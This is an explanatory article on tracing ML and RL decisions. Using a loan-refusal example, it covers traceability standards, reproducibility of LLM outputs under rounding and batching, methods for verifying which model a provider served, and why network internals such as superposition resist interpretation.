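# Tracing the Decisions of Machine Learning and Reinforcement Learning Systems

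## What it means to trace a decision

Tracing a decision means following it back to the information that went in, the calculation that turned it into an answer, the training that shaped the calculation, and the people who chose the data and the goal. This is routine for ordinary computer programs, and safety standards for aircraft and car software require a version of it. Machine learning systems are harder to trace because a training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces their steps from data. This is true of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind image recognition and chatbots, and of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

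### One refusal from two programs

Suppose someone who earns 30,000 a year applies to a bank for a loan. The applicant owes 15,000, has missed one payment in the past and has lived at the same address for four years. The bank's program has five lines:

```
1  if income < 20000:          refuse
2  if missed_payments > 2:     refuse
3  if debt > 0.4 * income:     refuse
4  if years_at_address < 1:    refuse
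5  otherwise:                  approve
```

The computer works down the list. Lines 1 and 2 do not apply. Line 3 compares the debt of 15,000 with 40% of the income, which is 12,000, and the result is a refusal. Anyone who can read the program can point to that line and work out that the same applicant would have got the loan with debts of 12,000 or less.

Now suppose the bank replaces the five lines with a neural network, a chain of simple calculations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The network receives the same four facts (income as 3.0 and debt as 1.5, both in tens of thousands, then 1 missed payment and 4 years). They go to a layer of 100 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. One unit might calculate

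$$-0.4(3.0) + 1.1(1.5) + 0.6(1) - 0.1(4) + 0.2 = 0.85$$

and pass on 0.85. A second layer of 100 units does the same with the outputs of the first, and a final unit turns the results into one number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability that the applicant will repay. Say it comes to 0.81. The bank lends only at 0.90 or above, so it refuses.

In a sense, this refusal also happens at one line, the comparison with 0.90. But every rejected applicant fails at that line, so it doesn't explain why this one did. The explanation lies in the network's 10,701 weights and constants, none of which stands for "too much debt". The unit above mixes debt with income, missed payments and address, and its output feeds 100 further units. A patient person could still learn a good deal about a network this small by experiment, but large language models have billions of weights or more.

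Nobody at the bank typed in the 1.1, either. It came out of training. The bank gathers records of past borrowers, marking each one $y_i = 1$ for repaid or $y_i = 0$ for not repaid. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on the records, and measures how wrong its predictions $p_i$ are with a loss function such as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right],$$

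which is close to zero when the network gives a high probability to what actually happened. For each weight $w$ the program then calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

This is gradient descent. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and a slope of 0.4, a weight of 1.100 becomes 1.096. The program repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of borrowers each time. The final weight is its random starting value plus the sum of these steps. Each step depended on the other weights at that moment, so a complete explanation of why the weight is 1.1 has to include the whole training run.

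A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the bank pasted the application into a language model and asked for a decision, the refusal would be a few tokens long, and most of the training examples behind it would be ordinary text unrelated to the bank's borrowers.

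In reinforcement learning, a system, or agent, learns from rewards rather than from a record of the right actions. It acts in one situation after another and receives a reward, a number that scores how things went. Its policy, usually computed by a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action. The policy is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The bank might have an agent adjust its customers' credit every month, with interest earned minus losses as the reward. Training makes an action more probable if high reward tended to follow it, whether at once or much later. A trajectory is one run of situations, actions and rewards, and the agent may refuse a customer this March because of how other customers' trajectories ended last December. Developers also train language models this way, with rewards from human ratings or automatic checks on the answers.

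### Where the word comes from

AI policy took the term traceability from software engineering. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the international standard for building and maintaining software, defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship among "logical entities" such as requirements, system elements, verifications or tasks, especially where one leads to another. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes this definition from the standard's 2026 edition alongside one from a 2010 technical report, which concerns how far each element of a software product has an established "reason for existing". The scope has widened since the 1998 IEEE guide cited in SEBoK's *Traceability (glossary)* (2025), which covered only relationships between "products of the development process" and so would leave out tasks performed and tests run.

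Both of Azarang's definitions treat traceability as a matter of degree, so a system can be traceable in one place and not in another. In the bank's network, it is easy to link the file of weights to the set of borrowers it was trained on, provided somebody noted which set that was, but hard to link this refusal to a particular weight. Nor could an engineer write down a reason for each weight to exist.

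In 2019 an independent expert group set up by the European Commission applied the idea to AI in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. As restated by PANELFIT, a European research project on ethics and data protection, the guidelines ask developers to document the data, how they gathered and labelled it, the algorithms and the system's decisions, all "to the best possible standard". This documentation is meant to help people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent the next mistake. That works for the five-line program, but the bank could keep every borrower record, the network's training code and a log of all its refusals and still not know why it output 0.81 for this applicant. The documents make an investigation possible, but someone still has to work out the reason from them.

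For Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, a system is traceable if people can establish how it worked and also "how it was created and for what purpose", which takes more than a record of its mechanism. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) compared AI principles and policy documents from around the world, derived a set of software requirements from them, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools that practitioners have.

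An example in Kroll (2020), a set of lecture slides titled *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, shows why a technical record should include a system's purpose. Studies in criminal justice have found that people turn up in court more often if someone sends them a reminder or pays their transit fare. A complete account of the arithmetic in a program that predicts who will fail to appear would not mention reminders, because the trouble is in choosing to predict absences rather than prevent them. The bank faces a similar choice. A network that predicts repayment would turn down different people from one that predicts profit, so whoever chose between them made a decision about this applicant before the applicant applied.

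*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar working definition of traceability: the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, with links back to design choices, data use and the people responsible. Under this definition, traceability is a property of the system, and a trace is the record or reconstruction.

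### Requirements, code and the missing middle

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a typical trace in ordinary software, in which an engineer types a requirement's identifier, such as REQ_123, in a comment just above the function that fulfils it. Many requirements are too general to code directly, so engineers refine them first. For example, they might refine the high-level requirement "Lend only to people who can afford the repayments" into the low-level requirement "Refuse if debt exceeds 40% of yearly income". DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, defines low-level requirements as those from which a programmer can write the code "without further information". Line 3 of the loan program therefore points to the low-level requirement, which points to the high-level one. The textbook page *Requirements traceability* describes a further link,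 from the requirement to the people who proposed it and their reasons.

Engineers use these links in both directions. Code that traces to no requirement may be unnecessary or may add a function that nobody wanted. If a requirement has no code linked to it, somebody has probably forgotten to implement it. When a requirement changes, the links also show which designs, code and tests are affected, according to NASA's software engineering handbook. The links don't prove that 40% is the right limit. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that a trace substitutes for a proper argument, and is valuable partly because it makes engineers think about a justification at all.

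They then asked what could play these roles when the code is a trained network, and concluded that the low-level requirements have no counterpart. If engineers could break the high-level requirement down into pieces precise enough to code, they could code the pieces by hand. Engineers turn to deep networks when they have tried to do this and failed. The main example is computer vision, where networks using breakdowns learned in training did better than decades of hand-built methods. So where a network makes sense, the low-level requirements in the middle of the chain are missing, and a weight can't be traced to any of them.

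As Aravantinos and Diehl note, this argument is more about the tasks people give to networks than about networks themselves, so it is very convincing for spotting pedestrians but less so for loans. Banks can write low-level requirements for lending, and the five lines are an example. A bank that trains a network instead presumably hopes for better predictions and chooses to give up the requirements.

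To fill this gap, Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the information sufficient to produce the network, as low-level requirements are sufficient to produce code. They settled on the training data, the architecture (the layout of the layers) and what they call the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, the step size, the random starting point, and the software and hardware versions. They also considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could do this automatically, but they judged the result useless because nobody could interpret the role of a single unit. Researchers have better tools now than in 2018, but single units are still hard to interpret, partly because several unrelated properties can overlap in the same units (superposition).

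They proposed tracing the engineers' decisions instead. One part of the proposal is a "domain coverage model", which divides up the situations the system must handle so that each training example has a stated place. For example, it divides "urban traffic" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. For the bank, the divisions might be first-time borrowers, the self-employed and pensioners, and a group with hardly any past borrowers would show up as a gap. The other part is designed for the way people build networks, which is by trial and error. They commonly document this process badly, according to Colantonio's encyclopedia entry *Traceability*. This part of the proposal links each version of the network to the previous one and to a score on an agreed measure, so that a reviewer can check that each change was an improvement.

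Aravantinos and Diehl name several weaknesses in this approach. A developer could submit the final version and claim it was a lucky first attempt. They also assume a data set that never changes, and they leave out reinforcement learning entirely. The paper includes the reviews from SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that rejected it for its 2019 meeting. One reviewer wrote that linking requirements to training data "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet the requirements, which seems right. A more basic problem for the refused applicant is that the chain of versions shows why the bank preferred this network to the previous one, but doesn't explain any individual refusal.

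### Transparency, explanation and auditability

People often use these three words as if they meant traceability. They come apart in practice.

A system is transparent to the extent that its workings and origins are open to inspection, whether or not anyone can understand them. If the bank published all 10,701 numbers in its network, the network would be about as transparent as a network can get, but the applicant would be no closer to knowing the reason for the decision. A system can also be traceable without being transparent. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. The owner may still have been able to trace how every subsidy was calculated.

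An explanation is a statement to a person of why the system gave one output and not another. Suppose a bank's letter reads "your debt is too high for your income". The letter correctly explains the five-line program's refusal, as line 3 proves. The same letter would sound just as sensible after the network's refusal, but that does not show that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed. One would check that by comparing the letter with a trace.

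A system is auditable if someone other than its builders or users can examine it against a stated standard. Kroll's slides describe auditing as examining evidence to make sure that it is materially correct. If the bank's developers keep thorough notes on every training run, but in files on their own laptops that any of them can edit, they can trace the network's history, but an auditor can't tell whether someone rewrote the notes last week. This is why *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes append-only storage, where people can add records but not alter old ones.

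### The links in a full trace

Put together, these demands give a chain of five links. The table sets them out for the loan.

| Link | Five-line program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What ran | The version of the program in use that day | The weights, the code around them, the 0.90 cut-off and the four numbers as the network received them |
| What in the input mattered | Debt and income | Some mixture of all four facts |
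| What was computed | Three comparisons | Thousands of multiplications and additions |
| Which training caused it | None; a person wrote line 3 | The past borrowers, the loss function, the random start and the order of the steps |
| Who chose the data and the goal | Whoever set the 40% limit | Whoever picked those borrowers, made repayment the target and set the cut-off |

Someone has to record what ran and who chose at the time, because later analysis is unlikely to recover either. Saving every intermediate number is not enough to show what mattered in the input or what the network computed. Analysts have to work these out, often by intervention, which means changing an input or an internal value, rerunning the model and seeing whether the output changes. Tracing a decision back to training takes both a record of the data and a way to find which parts of it made a difference. The analysis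 also depends on the records, because an analyst with the wrong version of the weights would be studying a different network from the one that made the decision.

Even the first link is often weak. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software and run AI models and agents. By default, none of them recorded a fingerprint of the full running configuration, meaning the model version together with its instructions, tools, retrieval settings and runtime settings. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the content itself, so any change to the content changes the code. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 kept version numbers by default, but what a version number refers to can change while the number stays the same. Azarang did not test the products, so actual practice could differ from the documentation. Outside such platforms there may be no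 record at all. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues copying AI-generated material into their work with nothing to show where it came from.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that a training record must cover the run as well as the ingredients, including the schedule of step sizes and the arrangement of the hardware, because the same ingredients can give different results. It finds that current tools only partly capture how the ingredients and the run connect to the resulting model. It also argues that developers could close this gap while keeping proprietary details private, by exchanging signed statements about what a model derives from. Buyers with considerable leverage do not always ask for these connections. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's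 software policy does not clearly require programmes to plan how they will link data versions, training settings and models from one release to the next.

The human choices may be the easiest link to record, but also the easiest to overlook. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps people took, starting with how they defined the problem. Cobbe and colleagues argue that when a decision goes wrong, the cause often lies outside the model, in the purpose someone gave it or in a mistaken assumption about how others would use it. They want organisations to keep records from the commissioning of a system through to the effects of its decisions. Commercial secrecy is part of the obstacle, but they also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people responsible do not think to write the relevant things down. Automatic logging, which the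 EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would record the network's 0.81 and the refusal that followed, but not the meeting at which someone at the bank settled on 0.90.

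## Rerunning a decision and getting the same result

The simplest test of a trace is to run the decision again. If the recorded program and input give the recorded answer, the record probably contains everything that mattered. The five-line loan program passes because 15,000 is more than 12,000 on any computer. The bank's small network nearly always passes too. Another machine might calculate 0.8100001 instead of 0.81, but that is still a refusal, and only an applicant extremely close to the 0.90 cut-off could get a different answer. Language models often fail because one answer can involve thousands of choices between tokens, some of them nearly tied, and each choice affects all the later ones.

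### What a rerun needs

| What to store | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name |
| The full input | Software often adds instructions, documents or the date to what the user typed |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how often the program takes a less likely token |
| The random seed | It fixes which random numbers the program draws |
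| Tool results | A credit check or web search may return something else next week |
| Software versions and number format | They affect how the computer adds and rounds |
| Type and number of chips | Different chips can round differently |

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Above zero, it draws tokens at random, but it calculates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed should give the same draws.

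The full input is easy to get wrong. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the outputs of language models on different GPUs. The template for one model, Llama 3.2, puts the current date into the instructions before the user's text, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs had different inputs. The date change looked just like a hardware effect and produced up to 37.6% divergence in comparisons that otherwise showed none.

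### From a busy server to a different answer

Many people expect a stored input to give the same text every time at temperature zero. It often doesn't, because computers round, and the result of rounding depends on the order of the steps:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The exact value of $10^{20} + 0.1$ has 22 digits, but an ordinary floating-point number holds only about 16. The computer drops the 0.1, so subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

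Language models usually run on a much coarser format, BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. A network's computation consists largely of sums like this, often with thousands of terms.

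The order changes with how many other people are using the server. A popular explanation is that a GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations a language model uses to generate text normally include no step that depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result, to the last bit, every time.

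Suppose the bank sends the loan application to a language model at three in the morning. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and at that hour the application may be alone in its batch. Giving each core a whole sum would leave most cores idle, so the software splits the sums across cores and adds up the subtotals. At noon the application shares a batch with dozens of other requests, which is enough work for every core to compute whole sums from start to finish. The same terms are now added in a different order, which changes the last digits of the results. These small differences pass through the layers and slightly change the score of each possible next token.

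In most models, only the number of other requests affects the result, not their content. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Which parts have room for a token can depend on what other users wrote.

A small change in the scores usually makes no difference to the text. If only two tokens are in the running, with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

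$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}},$$

and a small change in the gap between the scores changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.04, a probability of 0.50 moves by 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.0004. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, saw this pattern in four models on four kinds of chip. They ran each test 50 times and found noticeable variation in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but very little close to 0 or 1.

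Reruns diverge at near-ties, where two tokens have almost the same probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and from that point each run was continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Hundreds of tokens commonly matched before the first difference, but after it most pairs differed again almost at once.

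Rounding is more likely to change a longer answer. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, an answer of $L$ tokens changes with probability $1-(1-p)^L$, so a flip rate of one in 1,000 would alter about 63% of 1,000-token answers. Cooper and colleagues estimated $p$ from the size of the rounding noise and the frequency of near-ties. They typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they measured, which is close for such a simple model.

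### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

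Both continuations are true, so this flip is harmless. Yuan and colleagues tested cases where the answer could be wrong, giving maths and programming problems to four models at temperature zero. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. On a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With FP32, a format with more than twice as many bits for the digits, both variations disappeared on that test.

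A set of 30 problems exaggerates the effect because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16 (2.2% in FP32), but its accuracy varied by only about one point. Most of the divergence was therefore in the wording or the steps leading to an answer, or cancelled out across problems. This is reassuring for someone comparing models, but less so for a loan applicant, because the one answer that decides their loan could still change.

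No batch size is obviously safe either, since Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches and Fu and colleagues found more with large ones.

### Fixing the order of the additions

Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the sums on the GPU, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. For example, the standard software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. The new version always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

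The new kernels were slower. In a test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after the company improved one of them. The company had put little effort into optimisation, so the kernels could probably be made faster.

Gond and colleagues object that this slowdown affects everyone on the server even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. They tested SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, with 11 simultaneous requests. It generated 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

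An alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the normal fast way and then checks them. The check reruns the most recent tokens in a block of fixed size, which makes the order of addition the same every time. If all the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and continues from there. In the same test, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, the server redid at most 11% of tokens in the workloads tested.

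LLM-42 is off unless the user asks for it with each request. A bank can't know in advance which refusals applicants will contest, so it would need to turn LLM-42 on for every loan decision. Both LLM-42 and the kernels from Thinking Machines work only if the rerun uses the same type of GPU, which could be a problem for a bank that has replaced its hardware since the decision.

Using FP32 throughout makes differences between GPUs much rarer, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. But the order of addition still differs between GPUs, so a choice can still flip when two options are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that flips became about ten times rarer with each tenfold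 reduction in rounding noise, but found no noise level at which they stopped.

Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order for all GPUs. It also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose rounding is undocumented and differs between generations, and uses only basic operations that follow a common standard. They ran three small models on four sets of problems and three generations of Nvidia GPU. With standard software, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced different text on different GPUs. With ReproFuse, no problems differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and only one differed in the twelfth. They traced that difference to attention, a part of the calculation that ReproFuse does not yet cover. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It is not yet known whether the method works across chips from different manufacturers.

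### Checking which model answered

All of this assumes that whoever does the rerun knows which model to use. Customers usually have to trust the provider about this, and a provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper version. The provider may also be unaware of a fault. Karvonen and colleagues recount that a bug at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. Providers can also degrade a model deliberately. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable, in which Anthropic disclosed that it would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected use for frontier language model development. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about what runs as seriously as their published specifications for how models should behave.

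If rounding can change an honest answer, a mismatch on its own proves nothing. DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how large the mismatches are. The provider and the checker agree on a random seed. The checker then feeds the provider's whole text through a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token it would have picked. Common software picks a token by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $\ell_i$ and taking the highest total. If the checker would have picked token $\hat t$ and the provider reported $t^*$, the discrepancy is

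$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.30 for "refuse" and 5.28 for "approve". If the provider reported "approve", the discrepancy is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "approve" were 2.10, the discrepancy would be 3.20, which would be much harder to explain by rounding. The checker averages the discrepancy over many tokens and compares it with the average from runs known to have been reported honestly.

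In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, they could detect almost without error that a provider had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each to save money. Detecting smaller deviations took thousands of tokens. When one model's honest runs came from a mix of GPUs, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

A loan refusal of three tokens is therefore too short to check by itself, though a checker could test the provider over many decisions. Karvonen and colleagues also have a version that compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and detects 4-bit rounding from two tokens. The provider has to record and send these values, and they show that the model processed the text but not that it generated it. Both versions require a copy of the weights, so most outsiders can't use them to check a proprietary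 model.

Cryptography can remove that requirement. The provider commits to a model, in effect publishing a sealed fingerprint of its weights, and later supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given response. With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer can check the claim without learning the weights. The obstacle has been the time needed to generate a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a pass normally yields one new token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for billion-parameter models and proposes a scheme that requires less computation.

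Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for everyday chat but perhaps not for a few contested decisions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes it as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

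Other methods take less computation than rerunning a decision but require more trust. Some processors can certify which software and model they have loaded. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a workshop on these techniques, notes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that users must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and that current versions are generally impractical for the largest models. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it now attaches cryptographic signatures to all tokens in its internal traffic, which had already exposed one rare and harmless glitch. It had also built a prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a particular set of weights. An auditor could use such a check to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed evaluation.

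Exact reruns also let the bank isolate the effect of a single change. If it lowers the applicant's debt to 12,000 and the answer changes, it can be sure that the debt made the difference and not the number of other requests in the batch. But rerunning the original decision only confirms that the model refused the applicant and doesn't explain why.

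## Why a network's arithmetic does not read as reasons

A bank that can rerun a decision exactly can also print every step of it. For the loan network, the printout would contain 10,500 multiplications, the accompanying additions and the outputs of 201 units, ending with the 0.81. At 50 multiplications to a page, it would fill 210 pages and, like the published weights, would not give the refused applicant a reason. The main difficulty is knowing what to search for in the printout, since a computer can search 210 pages in an instant.

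### No part has a meaning in advance

In the five-line program, a programmer chose the word `debt` and used it for the applicant's debt. The network's four inputs and its output also have names, but nobody assigned a role to any of the units in between. Training adjusts these units only to improve the final predictions, and a great many arrangements of them give the same predictions.

The unit that passed on 0.85 for this applicant would pass on 1.70 if all its weights and its constant were doubled. If the weights given to this unit in the next layer were then halved, the network's answers would stay the same for every possible applicant. So the 0.85 has no meaning by itself, such as "85% of the way to too much debt". A unit's position is also arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the answers unchanged. Unit 37 in one network therefore need not resemble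 unit 37 in another trained on the same borrowers.

An analyst therefore has to work out a unit's meaning afterwards, from the inputs that make it active and from what later units do with its output, and can easily find meanings that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time picked out places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Several common methods for interpreting networks have a similar fault and can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of seeming to track debt by accident, a search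 through 10,000 units should turn up about ten that do. Méloux and colleagues want analysts to test each finding against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

### Concepts and neurons do not pair off

Researchers usually call the units neurons. A neuron doesn't have to stand for just one concept, and a concept can involve more than one neuron, which makes a network much harder to read.

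A network can spread one concept over many neurons, which researchers call a distributed representation. Line 3 of the loan program depends on how far the debt exceeds 40% of income. In tens of thousands, that is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 for this applicant. Suppose a network has these two neurons:

$$A = \text{debt} - 0.4\,\text{income} + 0.2\,\text{missed} = 0.5$$

$$B = \text{debt} - 0.4\,\text{income} - 0.2\,\text{missed} = 0.1$$

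If the next layer takes their average, the missed payments cancel and the result is exactly 0.3. The network has calculated the quantity in line 3, but neither neuron contains it. A person could spot this with two neurons, but it would be very hard with hundreds, each mixing in other things that cancel later.

Conversely, a single neuron can respond to several concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), a team at OpenAI described a neuron in the network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a photograph activates that neuron, the neuron's value alone doesn't show whether the photograph contains a cat.

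### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a language model reads letters from loan applicants and needs three features: the letter mentions a bankruptcy, it is in French, or it comes from a farmer. The model has only two neurons for them. Two numbers describe a point on a plane, so the model can give each feature a direction on the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

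$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The two neurons hold the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neuron values by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. A feature gives 1 when read along its own direction and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, when read along either of the others.

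| Active features | Neuron values | Readouts (bankruptcy, French, farmer) | After a cutoff at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bankruptcy and French | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes it. With two active features, only those two remain after the cutoff, each at half strength. If the model refused applicants whenever the bankruptcy readout passed 0.7, it would refuse a bankrupt applicant who wrote in English but not one who wrote in French. With all three features active, the directions cancel, and the model represents the letter the same way as one with none of the features.

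The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of letters, only about 1% of the letters with any of them have more than one, compared with about a third if each appears in 30%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two neurons and reconstruct them, and found that the networks kept more features when the features were rarer. When the features were always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

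Superposition would account for both problems with neurons. In the example, the second neuron is positive for French and negative for farmers, so it has two unrelated meanings, and the French feature needs both neurons. Someone who printed 0.5 and 0.87 would need to know the three directions to interpret these values, and the network doesn't come with a list of them. This is why many researchers stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to separate the overlapping features.

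### Effects that depend on combinations

Even clear labels for every neuron would not show how much each one mattered. Suppose a neuron calculates debt plus missed payments minus 2, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an applicant with a debt of 1.5 and one missed payment, it passes on 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5. Removing either the debt or the missed payment would reduce this to zero, so each, tested alone, seems responsible for the whole 0.5. There is no correct way to divide the 0.5 between them until someone chooses a rule.

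Testing every combination of a network's parts soon becomes impossible. Switching off the 200 inner neurons in the bank's network one at a time would take 200 reruns. Testing every pair would take 19,900 reruns, and testing every possible group would take more than 10<sup>60</sup>.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even if an analyst establishes that the network refused because of the debt, another network that predicts repayment just as well might have refused for a different reason. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same death. His example was a simple formula limited to five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and several can fit the data almost equally well but lead to quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

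In the bank's records, most people with high debts may also have missed a payment. One model could learn to refuse people with high debts and another to refuse people who have missed a payment, and each could be right about 90 of every 100 past borrowers. Both refuse this applicant. If the applicant pays the debt down to 12,000 and applies again, the first model approves and the second still refuses. If the two models make their mistakes about different people, they also give opposite answers for 20 of the 100 past borrowers.

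The bank could see this happen with just one method. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same procedure and the same data can produce models that perform equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. They called the problem underspecification, because the data and the procedure do not determine which of the equally good models training will produce. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The networks scored about the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

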